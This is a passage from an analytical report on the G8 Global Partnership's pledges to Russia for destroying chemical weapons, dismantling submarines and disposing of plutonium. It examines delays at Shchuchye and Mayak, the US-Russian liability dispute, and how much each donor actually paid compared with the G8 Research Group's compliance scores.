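| Spending | The donor's managers and Russian regulators, customs officers and visa officials | Missing permits, goods stuck at the border, no access to the site |
| Result | Russia | Missing power or water, a change of plan, a decision not to use what the donor had built |

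In her 2005 testimony, Flournoy said the Partnership's biggest obstacles arose between pledging money and spending it. She said every donor had run into problems with legal frameworks, liability or access to facilities, and some with more than one.

### Why parliaments held back

Congress stopped funding the Shchuchye plant before the Partnership existed. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006), an audit of the project, records that a two-year funding freeze delayed construction from March 2001 to March 2003. One complaint in Congress was that other countries were giving so little. After the freeze, the president still had to certify that the plant was in the interest of American national security. The Secretary of Defense had to certify, among other things, that Russia had allocated at least $25 million to destroying chemical weapons and had a practical plan for the whole stockpile.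 It was October 2005 before Russia approved a plan to destroy all of it by 2012.

Elsewhere, slow projects made parliaments reluctant to approve money, which slowed the projects further. The G8 Senior Group reported that in 2004 several parliaments wanted to see progress in Russia before they approved larger pledges. But projects could not advance without legal agreements, which took years, and Russian officials complained that they could not plan work around money that arrived late.

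It was reasonable for a parliament to refuse new money while its earlier pledges sat unspent. If France or Italy had pledged another €100 million in 2004, they would have been unable to spend that too. Refusing did more harm where a project was held up by a lack of money rather than the lack of a treaty. In 2006, only minimal work had begun at three of the seven chemical weapons destruction plants that Russia planned, and Russia was looking for donors for all three.

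### Agreements with Russia

In January 2003, the British minister Denis MacShane told Parliament that most of the work could not begin until Russia agreed to a satisfactory legal framework (Hansard, *Global Partners Agreement*). The Kananaskis guidelines were only a starting point for that framework.

According to Flournoy, new donors had to draft these agreements almost from nothing. Several Russian ministries had to approve each text, and a government reorganisation in 2004 changed which ones. More than a dozen foreign governments and organisations were assisting Russia at the time. Some agreements then had to go through both the donor's parliament and the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament.

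Italy and France lost the most time. By June 2004 Italy had signed agreements with Russia on submarines and chemical weapons, but the submarine work still had to wait for both parliaments to ratify the agreement. France was still considering whether to help with submarines. A year later Flournoy found that the two countries, which had pledged some of the largest contributions, had made almost no progress on projects, and that hundreds of millions of dollars could not be spent until a legal framework was in place. She blamed slow negotiations with Russia, but also cumbersome ratification at home and a lack of focused national leadership.

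The Italian delay lasted longest. Italy had promised about $400 million for a chemical weapons destruction plant at Pochep and another $430 million for submarines. Arms Control Today's *Kananaskis at Five*, a 2007 review by Paul Walker of the environmental group Global Green USA, gives two reasons why little of this had reached Russia. One was a disagreement over liability, which the two governments had just resolved. The other was Italy's budget deficit, which still held up the money. GAO's April 2006 list shows Italy as the second-largest donor to Russian chemical weapons destruction, with $440 million committed, but Walker estimated that Italy had spent about $11 million. In 2008 the G8 still described Italy's help at Pochep as planned, although Germany and Switzerland were already assisting there.

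Other donors dealt with the same Russian ministries and moved faster. Canada completed its framework and paid for projects in several areas within three years. Germany and Britain also signed agreements and made substantial progress on large projects. Russian procedure slowed every donor, but it cannot explain why Italy and France fell so far behind these three.

Piggy-backing let a donor without its own legal agreement with Russia use another donor's. To pay for a railway line at Shchuchye, Canada signed a memorandum with Britain, which already had an agreement with Russia and helped to carry out the work. Canada therefore did not have to wait for Moscow to approve a Canadian treaty. The Senior Group thought the arrangement could be a model for other countries without their own agreements. By 2004 Norway, the Czech Republic and the European Union were also sending money for Shchuchye through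 the British programme.

New Zealand committed $1.2 million to Shchuchye, Belgium $100,000 and Ireland $94,000, amounts that were also too small to justify a separate treaty. The same method did not fully work for Canada, a larger donor, which still had to negotiate its own agreement before it could fund submarine projects, according to *Submarine Dismantlement Assistance* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the American non-profit organisation associated with Sam Nunn.

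A small donor also had to accept the host's choice of project. At Shchuchye, piggy-backed money went mostly into power supply, the railway and equipment for a destruction building that Russia was responsible for. These donors could spend their money promptly, but the plant was still years from destroying any shells.

### The liability dispute and the plutonium plan

In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium. The combined amount was enough for more than 16,000 nuclear weapons, according to the U.S. State Department's *Signing of U.S.-Russian Plutonium Disposition Liability Protocol* (2006). They planned to turn it into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium for nuclear power reactors. By June 2004 Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had committed $800 million to the Russian half,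 but the main project could not start.

The obstacle was liability, the question of who pays if something goes wrong. Kucia reported in *Liability Concerns Jeopardize Renewal of Nonproliferation Programs* (2003) that the two governments had put off this question for building the Russian fuel plant. A separate 1998 agreement covered technical cooperation on plutonium, but American officials considered its liability protection too weak. They refused to renew it on the same terms, and it lapsed in July 2003. Construction had to start in 2004 for the two countries to begin disposing of plutonium in 2007 as planned.

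Washington wanted the liability terms of its 1992 "umbrella agreement", which covered the Pentagon's threat reduction work. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Near Liability Accord*, the agreement made Russia fully responsible for any nuclear accident at its facilities, even one caused on purpose. The Duma had never ratified it, and the two governments applied it provisionally. Russia wanted an exception for deliberate acts by a foreign government or its contractors. Most European donors could accept the exception, Flournoy told Congress, but the American refusal nearly halted the $2 billion multilateral plan.

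The liability dispute stopped work well before construction could begin. The French company Cogema had designed the fuel plant and given the design to an American-based consortium. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported that the consortium could not pass the design to contractors in Russia until the governments settled the dispute. The matching plant in the United States was also delayed.

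A dispute over who would pay for sabotage by an American delayed the plutonium plan for more than three years. Negotiators reached a preliminary deal in July 2005. Russian officials then took more than a year to vet the text, and the two governments signed it on 15 September 2006. Under the compromise, described in Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Sign Plutonium Accord*, the two governments consult if Russia alleges that an American has caused damage deliberately. If they do not settle the matter within 90 days, Russia may take action against the individual, but not against the American government or an American company.

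Liability was probably not the only problem. Bellona asked whether the State Department was trying to bury the programme or save it. Senator Pete Domenici, who had secured its first $200 million in 1998, blamed opposition within the American government for the delay. Money was also short. *Excess plutonium problems*, a March 2005 post on the research blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, reported that Rosatom, Russia's nuclear agency, had postponed its fuel plant indefinitely because the project was almost $400 million below its $1.2 billion budget. That is roughly the gap between the budget and the $800 million the six donors had committed. With a liability agreement in 2003, the donors could have started on the plant, but they would not have had enough to finish it.

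By 2006 the delay had also weakened support in Washington. The House of Representatives cut $320 million from the American side of the programme, and David Hobson, who led the move, argued that Russia no longer wanted to use MOX. Digges (2006), writing for Bellona days after the signing, thought that the lack of American funding and Russia's changes of mind could still make the programme fail. In 2007 the two governments agreed on a new plan for the Russian plutonium, and in 2010 they amended the treaty to match. Russia suspended the treaty in October 2016, citing "unfriendly actions of the United States", and formally withdrew in 2025 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement*, 2025).

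### Shchuchye: contracts, customs and visas

The United States had an agreement, an appropriation and, after March 2003, permission to build a plant at Shchuchye. The plant was to destroy about 14 percent of Russia's chemical weapons, 5,440 tonnes of nerve agent in small munitions. In 1999 the Pentagon expected the plant to cost about $750 million and start operating in 2006. By 2003 the Pentagon expected a cost of more than $1 billion and a start in 2009. The later GAO audit describes in unusual detail what can happen to money after negotiations end.

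The main contractor was Parsons, an American company that hired Russian firms for the building work. It could choose only from a list that the Russian government had drawn up and a joint commission had examined. Of the five firms chosen by 2003, American officials thought three capable of the larger jobs. One of the three, Magnitostroy, went bankrupt in 2005 after a senior executive embezzled millions of dollars. That left two possible bidders for the biggest contract, which was to complete the main destruction building, and one withdrew in December 2005.

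The remaining firm asked for $310 million. The Pentagon had budgeted $71 million, and an independent analysis supported Parsons's estimate of $56 million. With no competitor, the bidder had little reason to lower its price, and negotiations failed even with help from the Russian government. Parsons cancelled the tender in March 2006 and started again a month later, after Russia had added three firms to the list. The delay had been costing more than $3 million a month in salaries, rent and transport since October 2005. By the end of May 2006, at least $24 million had been spent this way without any progress on the main building.

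Customs caused another delay. American equipment was exempt from Russian value added tax, but an official had to approve each exemption. When Russia reorganised its government in early 2004, it dissolved the responsible office, and for more than six months no agency could give approval. All equipment shipments from the United States stopped, which set construction back by three months. Most of the American staff could get only six-month visas and had to leave Russia while officials there issued new ones. One Pentagon official said this travel had cost about $3 million by November 2005. That same month, a new Russian regulator made a surprise inspection and found that the project had broken rules that neither Parsons nor the Pentagon had known about.

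Parsons deserves some of the blame too. The Pentagon criticised the company for a "lack of urgency" over the main building, and GAO found that its monthly cost reports had left out almost $29 million of actual costs over five months. The Pentagon could no longer say what the plant would cost or when it would be ready.

Even a finished plant depended on Russia, which was responsible for the utilities and for a second destruction building. When the auditors visited in November 2005, Russia had installed one of the three power lines the plant needed. It had also promised to connect local homes to gas, but had run the pipeline through the town without doing so, and American officials worried that angry residents might turn against the project.

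The United States and Russia disagreed more deeply over which munitions to destroy first. The United States considered those at Shchuchye urgent because they were small and therefore easier to steal. Russia had to meet the deadlines of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which are set as percentages of the total stockpile, and needed to destroy 20 percent by April 2007. It gave priority to sites with large munitions because these contain more agent apiece. By 2006, GAO was warning that the Shchuchye plant, which the United States had designed as a pilot to get Russian destruction started, might no longer be a Russian priority.

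In 2007 the United States and Russia agreed that Russia would take over most of the remaining construction of the chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuchye, which was half built. The Bush administration would not ask Congress for more money, arguing that the United States had done what it had promised. Walker disagreed, because the United States had originally offered Russia a plant ready to run. The House approved another $42.7 million despite the administration's position, while the Senate's bill contained $1 million for chemical weapons destruction. The plant was still under construction in the summer of 2008.

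### Secret sites and the empty store at Mayak

Donors wanted to see what they were paying for, and Russia did not want foreigners near its warheads. Wintrol's 2006 analysis, *The Global Partnership*, reports that Russia refused access to warhead storage sites and to projects where donors had installed equipment. Western governments then struggled to persuade their legislatures that the money was well spent. Both sides had good reasons for their positions. Donors could not confirm that the security work had been done without inspecting it, but inspectors would also learn where Russia's protection of its warheads was weak.

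American aid for securing warheads and nuclear materials slowed as a result. By Flournoy's figure, only 46 percent of them had received any security upgrade in 2005. Presidents Bush and Putin agreed that February to improve nuclear security. In April the US Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, spoke of improved access, but the Russian defence minister said that American visits to nuclear installations were "not under consideration". Work continued nonetheless, and by 2007 programmes had upgraded 75 percent of the nuclear sites of concern, including all 50 navy sites. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that the dispute over access delayed this spending without preventing it.

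Japan met the same problem with submarines. Its first project was to dismantle a single Victor III attack submarine in the Russian Far East, with further work to follow. Flournoy cites this aid as another case where Japan's need for access and Russia's secrecy caused delays. Japan's parliament was reluctant to vote new money while the old was unspent, so secrecy at a shipyard could delay the next pledge as well as the current project.

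At Mayak, a nuclear complex in the southern Urals, the delay came at the last stage, after the facility had been built. The United States helped Russia build storage there for plutonium and highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons. Estimates of the American share of the cost range from about $206 million, half the price Bellona gives, to the $397.5 million Rosatom reported. A Russian state commission accepted the building on 10 December 2003, but it did not receive its first material until 11 July 2006, two years and seven months later.

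Wintrol attributes the delay to the two governments' failure to agree on how the United States could check what went into the store. Some Russians saw the building itself as a danger. Digges (2004) describes an open letter to Putin arguing that it would give the Pentagon an inside view of Russia's nuclear defences and concentrate a great deal of bomb material in one place. Duma deputies made similar objections. But Digges also reported in December 2004 that the facility needed at least another year of construction, although Rosatom said builders had finished in 2003. If Digges was right, unfinished work explains much of the time the facility stood empty.

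When loading began, it was not clear that the governments had settled their disagreements on transparency, access and liability. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Mayak Production Association* says they had, but its source, a 2006 post on the blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, is much less certain and suggests that the United States may have given up and decided that safe storage mattered more.

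Russia also used less of the building than the Americans had expected. Its designers had planned for 50 tonnes of plutonium and 200 tonnes of uranium. In 2003 the Russian minister of atomic energy, Alexander Rumyantsev, announced that it would hold 25 tonnes of plutonium and no uranium. He could do so because the two governments had never signed an agreement on the facility's form. Russia later said that it would fill 1,689 of the 3,168 storage cells, a little over half. An earlier American project, a plant for disposing of liquid rocket fuel, was never used at all. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) found that the plant and another failed project in Russia had cost the United States almost $200 million.

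### What donors and Russia said about the delays

Western officials tended to blame the delays on Russian secrecy, taxes and slow ratification. Annalisa Giannella, the European Union's senior non-proliferation official, said the difficulties of working in Russia "do not encourage us to envisage more projects". American officials at Shchuchye suspected that most of Russia's requests for new technical features were attempts to shift costs to the United States, though they agreed to some, including a $12 million laboratory building.

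Russian officials complained above all that the money was late. In 2007 Valery Biryukov of the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the large donors had not met their obligations and the smaller ones paid irregularly, so aid "flows in unpredictable ways". Natalia Kalinina, a senior Russian audit official, calculated that by mid-2006 foreign partners had provided only 22 percent of the money they had pledged for submarines. For chemical weapons she put the figure at 18 percent, or $298 million out of $1.65 billion.

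Donors counted far more than Russia did. Walker put their contributions to chemical weapons destruction at about $2.1 billion and explained most of the gap by noting that donors usually paid contractors from their own countries, such as Parsons, so the money never appeared in a Russian ministry's accounts. This must explain part of the gap, but Walker's own figures for individual donors add up to only about $1.4 billion. More than $1 billion of that is money Congress had appropriated, whether or not the Pentagon had paid it out. Some of the money Russia said was missing had therefore not been spent.

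Russia's other grievance was that donors followed their own priorities. Russia wanted work on chemical weapons and submarines, partly because of its treaty deadline and partly because it feared environmental damage. Many Western donors preferred to secure nuclear and biological facilities and retrain weapons experts. Russia also objected when donors proposed to move money to other countries. To Moscow, the conditions that Congress attached to Shchuchye looked like another case of donors deciding what Russia needed and what it must do first to get it.

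There is some evidence for each side's view. Only Russian officials could have kept the tax office open or let more building firms bid. But Congress froze the Shchuchye money, Italy ran the deficit, and the United States held out for liability terms that most European donors did not need. Money generally moved fastest when Russia wanted the project and the donor asked for little access to secret sites, which favoured scrapping old submarines over protecting warheads.

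In 2008 the G8 agreed to concentrate its efforts in Russia on chemical weapons and submarines, expecting this to speed up the work. Its report that year, six years after the Kananaskis summit, still listed information, site access and tax exemption among the things donors needed from Russia. The report called "predictable disbursement of funds" equally essential.

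## Which foreign donors paid

By June 2007, halfway through the Global Partnership's ten years, the European Union had paid half of its pledge. The United States, Britain, Canada and Germany had each paid between a quarter and two fifths of theirs. France had paid 14 percent, Japan 4 percent and Italy 3 percent.

These figures originally come from an annex to the G8's 2007 report, in which each government stated its own contribution. The G8 Research Group's *Global Partnership against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction*, a 2008 compliance report, lists them beside the pledges but gets two pledges wrong. It gives France's pledge as €1 billion instead of €750 million and lists Britain's $750 million pledge in euros. The table uses the correct pledges and adds each donor's most recent figure.

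| Donor | Pledge | Paid by June 2007 | Share | Later figure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €1 billion | €502 million | 50% | €635 million (spring 2008) | 64% |
| United States | $10 billion | $3.66 billion | 37% | about $5 billion (spring 2008) | 50% |
| United Kingdom | $750 million | £118 million (about $235 million) | 31% | – | – |
| Canada | C$1 billion | C$288 million | 29% | C$400 million (November 2008) | 40% |
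| Germany | €1.5 billion | €414 million | 28% | almost €750 million (January 2008) | 50% |
| France | €750 million | €108 million | 14% | €135 million (2010) | 18% |
| Japan | $200 million | $7.5 million | 4% | – | – |
| Italy | €1 billion | €29.7 million | 3% | €140 million (2010) | 14% |
| Norway and other donors outside the G8 | about $234 million (as of 2005) | – | – | $375 million (2010) | 160% |

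A donor that spread its payments evenly over the decade would have paid 50 percent by June 2007, 58 percent by spring 2008 and 80 percent by mid-2010. This is a harsh test for the early years, because most donors first had to negotiate agreements with Russia, and a large plant costs little until building starts. It is a fairer test for 2010, when only two years were left.

The shares compare payments with pledges in the same currency because exchange rates changed so much. The G8 Research Group's *2008 Interim Compliance Report* (2008) values a pledge of €1 billion at $941 million using 2002 rates and at $1.5 billion using 2008 rates. Converting a donor's payments at the later rate and its pledge at the earlier one would overstate the share paid by more than half.

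The French and Italian figures for 2010 need a similar correction. Akbulut, citing a 2011 study of the Partnership by Heyes, Bowen and Chalmers, writes that Italy had spent $140 million of $1 billion and France $135 million of $750 million. But both pledges were in euros, as a footnote in the same paper confirms, and the spending probably was too. France had already reported spending €108 million by June 2007, or about $146 million at that year's rate, so a total of $135 million in 2010 would leave almost no French spending over the next three years. If the spending figures were in dollars, the shares of the pledges spent would fall to about 14 percent for France and 11 percent for Italy at May 2005 exchange rates.

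### The donors that kept paying

The European Union was the only large donor spending ahead of an even pace. The G8 Research Group's *Nonproliferation*, which covers the year after the July 2008 summit, reports that the EU had spent €635 million by spring 2009, €133 million more than a year earlier. At that rate, the EU would have delivered its full pledge in 2011.

It is harder to say what the European money bought, because from 2007 the EU paid its contribution out of two general funds, one for nuclear safety abroad and one for neighbouring countries. It set aside €524 million for the nuclear safety fund for 2007 to 2013 but did not specify how much would go to Partnership projects. Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008), a State Department cable, reports that at a meeting in January 2008 the Russian representative, Anatoly Antonov, asked the other members where the EU's money had gone. Antonov may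 have been thinking of how little had reached the submarine yards and chemical weapons plants that Russia cared about most.

The United States had spent about $5 billion by spring 2008, a little less than an even pace required. To finish by mid-2012, it then had to pay roughly $1.2 billion a year, close to what it was already budgeting. Jenkins wrote in 2010 that the United States would fulfil its commitment by 2012. Even Antonov, who was looking for governments to blame, accepted that the Americans were clearly meeting their pledge, but he added that they had already been spending $1 billion a year before 2002.

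The United States reported $3.66 billion for June 2007, far less than the roughly $6.3 billion in funding that Wier and Bunn's figures imply for fiscal years 2003 to 2007. Work outside the former Soviet Union explains some of the gap. Much of the rest was probably money that Congress had approved but the departments had not yet paid out, as at Shchuchye.

Germany started slowly. By 2005 it had spent the equivalent of $206.5 million, according to Wintrol, or 14 percent of $1.5 billion. The annex gives €414 million for June 2007, but seven months later Rüdiger Lüdeking, a German disarmament official, put the total at almost €750 million. Germany is unlikely to have paid out the difference in that time. The G8 Research Group's account of one of the largest German projects, the store for submarine reactor compartments at Sayda Bay near Murmansk, mentions a 2007 appropriation of only €57 million.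 Lüdeking may have included money under contract, or the annex may have left some spending out.

The share of its pledge that Germany had delivered also depends on which figure is used for the pledge. Germany had delivered almost €750 million, or about half of €1.5 billion. Because the euro had risen to about $1.49, that was about three quarters of $1.5 billion, the figure that the G8 listed from 2004. Germany was still paying, and two chemical weapons destruction plants that it had helped to fund, at Gorny and Kambarka, had finished their work by the time of the G8's 2009 report.

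Canada spent its pledge more slowly than its reputation suggested. It had spent C$90.8 million by 2005 and C$400 million by November 2008, when an even pace would have required about C$640 million. Between June 2007 and November 2008 it spent about C$79 million a year, and it needed to spend more than twice that each year to fulfil the pledge by mid-2012. It did announce new money, with up to C$100 million for the chemical weapons plant at Kizner in October 2007 and another C$180 million in June 2009, mostly for Russia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. Canada was also one of the more open donors, since its government published reports to Parliament summarizing its spending.

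Britain had paid about 31 percent of its pledge by June 2007, at about $2 to the pound. In late 2005 its trade ministry, which ran the nuclear projects, expected to spend £35 million that financial year. Five more years at that pace would have brought Britain to about 78 percent by 2012, not counting the chemical and biological projects that the defence ministry paid for. In early 2008 Britain told Russia it could not carry out its planned work at Kizner, but promised to keep the money available for other projects in Russia. This suggests it was changing plans rather than trying to save money.

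By their own figures, these last three governments were behind an even pace of spending. But they had projects under way, and their spending was still rising as of the last available total. It would be unfair to group them with donors that had paid almost nothing after five years.

### Italy, France and Japan

At the January 2008 meeting, Antonov said that Italy, Japan and France had fallen short on their pledges. He had a motive to complain, because Russia wanted to stop the Partnership from expanding to other parts of the world and argued that members should first pay what they owed in Russia. But the same three countries ranked last in the donors' own figures from seven months earlier.

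By 2006 Italy had assigned €805 million, most of its pledge: €360 million to submarines, €365 million to chemical weapons and €80 million to plutonium. A year later it had paid €29.7 million. The budget deficit and the disagreement over liability explain much of this delay. At the 2008 meeting the Italian delegate, Gianluca Alberini, said that Italy would still spend the rest of its pledge. He also warned that paying for projects outside the former Soviet Union would dilute Italy's commitments there.

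Some of the money then arrived. In July 2008 Rosatom announced that Italy would provide €71.5 million for a ship to carry spent nuclear fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated Italy's contribution at €155 million for Andreeva Bay, a former naval base with a large store of nuclear waste. If the 2010 figure is in euros, Italian spending had grown almost fivefold in three years. According to the G8's 2010 report, the waste facility at Andreeva Bay was not expected to open until 2015, so part of the Italian money was probably due after the ten years ended.

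Italy had promised most of its chemical weapons money to the destruction plant at Pochep, but the G8 reports of 2009 and 2010 named Germany and Switzerland as the foreign donors there and listed Italy only among fifteen donors at Shchuchye. Italy therefore seems never to have paid most of the €365 million. At its 2007 to 2010 pace of about €37 million a year, it would have needed another 23 years to pay the rest of its pledge.

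France had done less to assign its money. In May 2006 a French minister said the country had committed €200 million of the promised €750 million, so nearly three quarters of the pledge was not assigned to any project. France spent about €24 million a year from 2003 to mid-2007. If the 2010 figure is in euros, spending then fell to about €9 million a year, and at that rate France would have needed 68 years to spend the remaining €615 million.

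The French projects that went ahead were useful but small. France paid for surveys and urgent work at Gremikha, another old submarine base, and for refitting a nuclear waste incinerator at Severodvinsk. It also gave €40 million to a multilateral fund for cleaning up nuclear sites in north-west Russia.

In 2005 Flournoy had blamed slow negotiations and ratification, which can explain a late start but not why French spending would fall after 2007. When Antonov asked what France had done with its pledge, the only French remarks recorded in the American cable were about new threats and the need for a flexible framework. The cable contains no French explanation for leaving most of the pledge unassigned.

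Japan spent very little of its pledge, which was itself small at $200 million. Wintrol puts its spending by 2005 at the equivalent of $6.9 million, and the total was still only $7.5 million in June 2007. Japan had divided the pledge equally between plutonium disposal and submarines. It could not spend the plutonium half while the United States and Russia argued over liability, so the delay was not entirely Japan's fault.

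Japan had a weaker excuse for the submarine half. In November 2005 it agreed to help dismantle five Pacific Fleet submarines at $5 million to $15 million each, and the next year it announced ¥20 billion, or about $174 million, for the programme. Even at $15 million each, the five would have cost only $75 million. By January 2008 Japan had dismantled two submarines in five years, according to Antonov. In May 2009 it signed an arrangement to supply equipment for a reactor store at Razboinik Bay, but a year later the G8 still expected the delivery "to take place later".

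A reluctant parliament and Russian secrecy also held Japan back. But Canada and Germany spent far more, even though they also had to deal with secret shipyards, in a different part of Russia.

Italy is best described as a late payer for its nuclear projects and a non-payer for its largest chemical project. France seems closest to a government that never intended to spend its whole pledge, or at least never made the decisions needed to spend it. Akbulut, writing in 2012 and 2013, named both as members that had not met their commitments, so neither caught up by the deadline. Japan's totals stop too early to tell whether it paid late or hardly at all.

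### Norway and the smaller donors

The donors outside the G8 did better as a group. By June 2005 nine of them had promised a total of about $234 million, and by 2010, according to the study by Heyes and colleagues, countries outside the G8 had spent $375 million. That was probably more than Italy and France had spent together, although they had pledged €1.75 billion. Even if their spending figures are in euros, the total is about $356 million at the May 2005 exchange rate.

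The 160 percent in the table somewhat overstates how much the small donors paid relative to their pledges. Several countries that later contributed, including South Korea, had not named a sum by 2005, so the $375 million includes their spending but the $234 million includes no pledge from them. The euro and the Norwegian krone also rose, which made the same payments look larger in dollars. Still, these effects would have to be very large to hide a shortfall among the small donors like Italy's or France's.

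Norway had promised €100 million, more than half of the group's total, so it would be hard to reach $375 million without substantial Norwegian spending. The 2010 report lists Norway as a donor in most areas of the work: chemical weapons at Shchuchye, submarines, the clean-up at Andreeva Bay, security for nuclear materials, and the recovery of radioactive generators that had powered remote lighthouses. In February 2008 Norway agreed to share with Britain the £3.9 million cost of scrapping one old submarine. Norway borders Russia not far from the submarine bases, which gave it a more direct interest in the work than most members had.

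Other small donors paid for more than one project. Sweden contributed to two chemical weapons destruction plants and to Andreeva Bay. Switzerland paid for power lines at two plants that Russia had otherwise funded mostly by itself. In April 2009 New Zealand agreed to give $350,000 to a US-run project for radiation monitors on Kazakhstan's borders. A year later it joined a Canadian project to protect Russian nuclear material.

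Piggy-backing probably explains part of this record, because a small donor could transfer its money to Britain or Canada and count it as delivered. A finance ministry would also have saved little by withholding such small sums, whereas Italy's would have saved hundreds of millions of euros.

### How far the figures can be trusted

No outside body audited the Partnership's accounts as a whole. Each government reported its own contribution, and the G8 collected the reports. According to the 2005 summit report (reproduced in The World and Japan Database 2005), the working group had examined "in depth" how members exchanged information on funding, and the result was a set of national reports attached as an annex. Wintrol wrote a year later that "no comprehensive accounting is available" and that members disagreed over how to measure the sums reaching Russia.

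The word "contributions" could therefore cover different things. One government might report only bills it had paid, while another might include signed contracts, transfers to an international fund that had not yet spent them, or the salaries of its own officials. The British figures show how much this could matter:

- In December 2005 the government expected to have met £150 million of its pledge by the end of that financial year.
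- The G8 annex of June 2007 credited Britain with £118 million.
- In July 2007 a British ministry's website gave £82 million, "pledged and spent", for the whole period to March 2012.
- The G8 Research Group then reported that by spring 2008 Britain had spent "at least" $4.3 million.

The £82 million may cover only one ministry's programme. The $4.3 million must be a mistake, because the same entry describes Britain as very slightly behind schedule. If the decimal point is misplaced, the correct figure would be $430 million, which fits that description but would mean that British spending nearly doubled in a year. The table therefore leaves the figure out.

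Even the size of the British pledge caused confusion. In UK Parliament's *G8 Global Partnership*, a written exchange from 2003, the MP Menzies Campbell asked how much of the pledged £750 million Britain had paid. The minister replied that the pledge was for up to $750 million. The G8 Research Group later gave the same pledge in euros.

Russian and donor counts differed even more. The G8 Research Group's *Non-proliferation* (2006) cites a Russian legislator's count that Germany had provided $80.6 million directly to Russia by January 2006. In the same entry, it states that Germany had invested €160 million in the Kambarka plant alone by March. Both figures may be right, because Germany could pay German firms to build equipment for Kambarka without sending the money through Russia.

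The views of people who followed the Partnership were close to what the figures later suggested. Wintrol reports that in 2005 the PIR Center, a research institute in Moscow, informally polled officials and independent experts. Roughly 80 percent saw a significant gap between what governments pledged and what Russia received, and 75 percent answered no when asked whether the members had made the $20 billion a floor and not a ceiling. That July, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) wrote that many G8 pledges "remain nothing more than promises".

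The poll is still weak evidence. Wintrol gives neither the number of respondents nor how the PIR Center chose them. The first question covered only money that arrived in Russia, not payments to a donor's own contractors. And three years into a ten-year pledge, the sums received would have fallen short of the sums promised even if every donor was on schedule. The poll shows that informed people were already sceptical in 2005, but it can't be used to tell slow donors from those that would never pay.

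Despite these faults, the main differences between donors are too large to be accounting errors. A different definition of spending might move Germany from 28 to 40 percent or Britain from 31 to 25, but it could hardly raise Italy's 2007 figure from €29.7 million to €500 million. Governments also had a strong incentive to report as much as they could, so a reported figure of 3 or 4 percent is unlikely to be too low. In 2009, under Italy's chairmanship, the G8 acknowledged that "further progress is needed to complete turning initial pledges into projects".

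### Where the compliance scores disagree with the money

The G8 Research Group gave +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. The table shows three rounds of the group's final scores for the Global Partnership, alongside the share of its pledge that each donor had paid by June 2007.

| Donor | Score, June 2006 | Score, 2007–08 | Score, 2008–09 | Share paid by June 2007 |
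|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | +1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| United States | +1 | +1 | +1 | 37% |
| United Kingdom | +1 | 0 | +1 | 31% |
| Canada | +1 | 0 | +1 | 29% |
| Germany | +1 | +1 | +1 | 28% |
| France | +1 | 0 | −1 | 14% |
| Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | 4% |
| Italy | +1 | 0 | 0 | 3% |

The G8 Research Group gave every member full marks in June 2006, although Japan had spent less than 4 percent of its pledge. The group justified Italy's score by citing talks about dismantling a nuclear cruiser, a new legal framework and sums that Italy planned to spend by 2013. Its interim scores from that February were even odder, with Italy at +1 and France at 0, even though France had already spent about €47 million in 2003 and 2004, more than Italy would report three years later.

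The later rounds of grading were stricter, and Japan's failing marks match its low spending. But the European Union, the only large donor ahead of schedule, received the same middling grade as Italy, which had paid about 5 percent of what the group thought it should have paid by the end of 2008. France had paid several times Italy's share but received a lower grade.

For 2008–09 the group published its method. It assumed that each donor should pay an equal amount every year, and called this its "minimum funding formula". A member could earn +1 if it kept up its funding and continued its existing programmes, and 0 if it paid much less than the formula required or started no new projects. The European Union met the published rule for +1, but the graders marked it down because they found no new projects. Italy stayed at 0 partly because it had just announced the ship for spent fuel.

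The group's arithmetic was also unreliable. It calculated that Italy should have spent €726 million by the end of 2008, but spreading Italy's pledge evenly over ten years from June 2002 gives about €650 million. It judged Canada "on track" with C$400 million spent by November 2008, although by the group's own principle Canada should have spent about C$640 million.

The disagreement arises partly because the group graded each government only on what it had done since the last summit. A government that had paid almost nothing since 2002 could score well by announcing a project in the right year. The European Union scored badly because it announced little, even though it paid steadily.

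## Russia's own spending and whether the total reached $20 billion

Russia was the Partnership's main recipient and also one of its largest contributors. On 10 January 2003 it pledged $2 billion over ten years, including $204 million for that year, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard. Walker found that by 2007 Russia had already spent slightly more than its whole pledge. Denmark was the only other member to have done so. The annex to the Global Partnership Working Group's *Rapport annuel 2010 du Groupe de travail sur le Partenariat mondial (GTPM)* put Russian spending at $5 billion on chemical weapons and $618 million on submarines, a total of 2.8 times the pledge.

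It is uncertain which years the $5 billion covers. Akbulut takes it as the total for 2002 to 2012, which would include two years of planned spending. But the annex gives those dates for a separate $2 billion commitment and lists the $5 billion under the heading "June 2002–2010". If the heading is right, Russia spent about $3.6 billion in the three years after mid-2007, or $1.2 billion a year, and its total by 2012 was well above $5.6 billion. The $5 billion is a round figure that Russia reported itself and did not divide among its plants.

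### Why Russia spent so much more than it pledged

Russia had planned from the start to spend more than it pledged. Interfax's *Russia to spend some USD3bn on chemical disarmament program*, evidently from April 2003, gives the planned cost to Russia up to 2012 as 90.2 billion roubles, then about $2.9 billion. That was almost 50% more than the pledge, even though the pledge also had to cover submarines. Costs then rose, and by 2007, Walker writes, Russia expected its whole chemical weapons programme to cost $7 billion to $8 billion.

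The Chemical Weapons Convention gave Russia a reason to pay. It required members to destroy their stockpiles within ten years of April 1997. Russia warned the other members that year that it would need foreign partners, and it later asked to move its deadline from 2007 to 2012 because it lacked the money, as Bellona reported. Russia also had to meet interim targets. According to the annex's dates, it had destroyed 1 percent of its main category of chemical weapons by April 2003, 20 percent by April 2007 and 45 percent by November 2009. The figure was only about 3 percent in March 2006, so Russia did most of the work for the second target in the thirteen months before April 2007.

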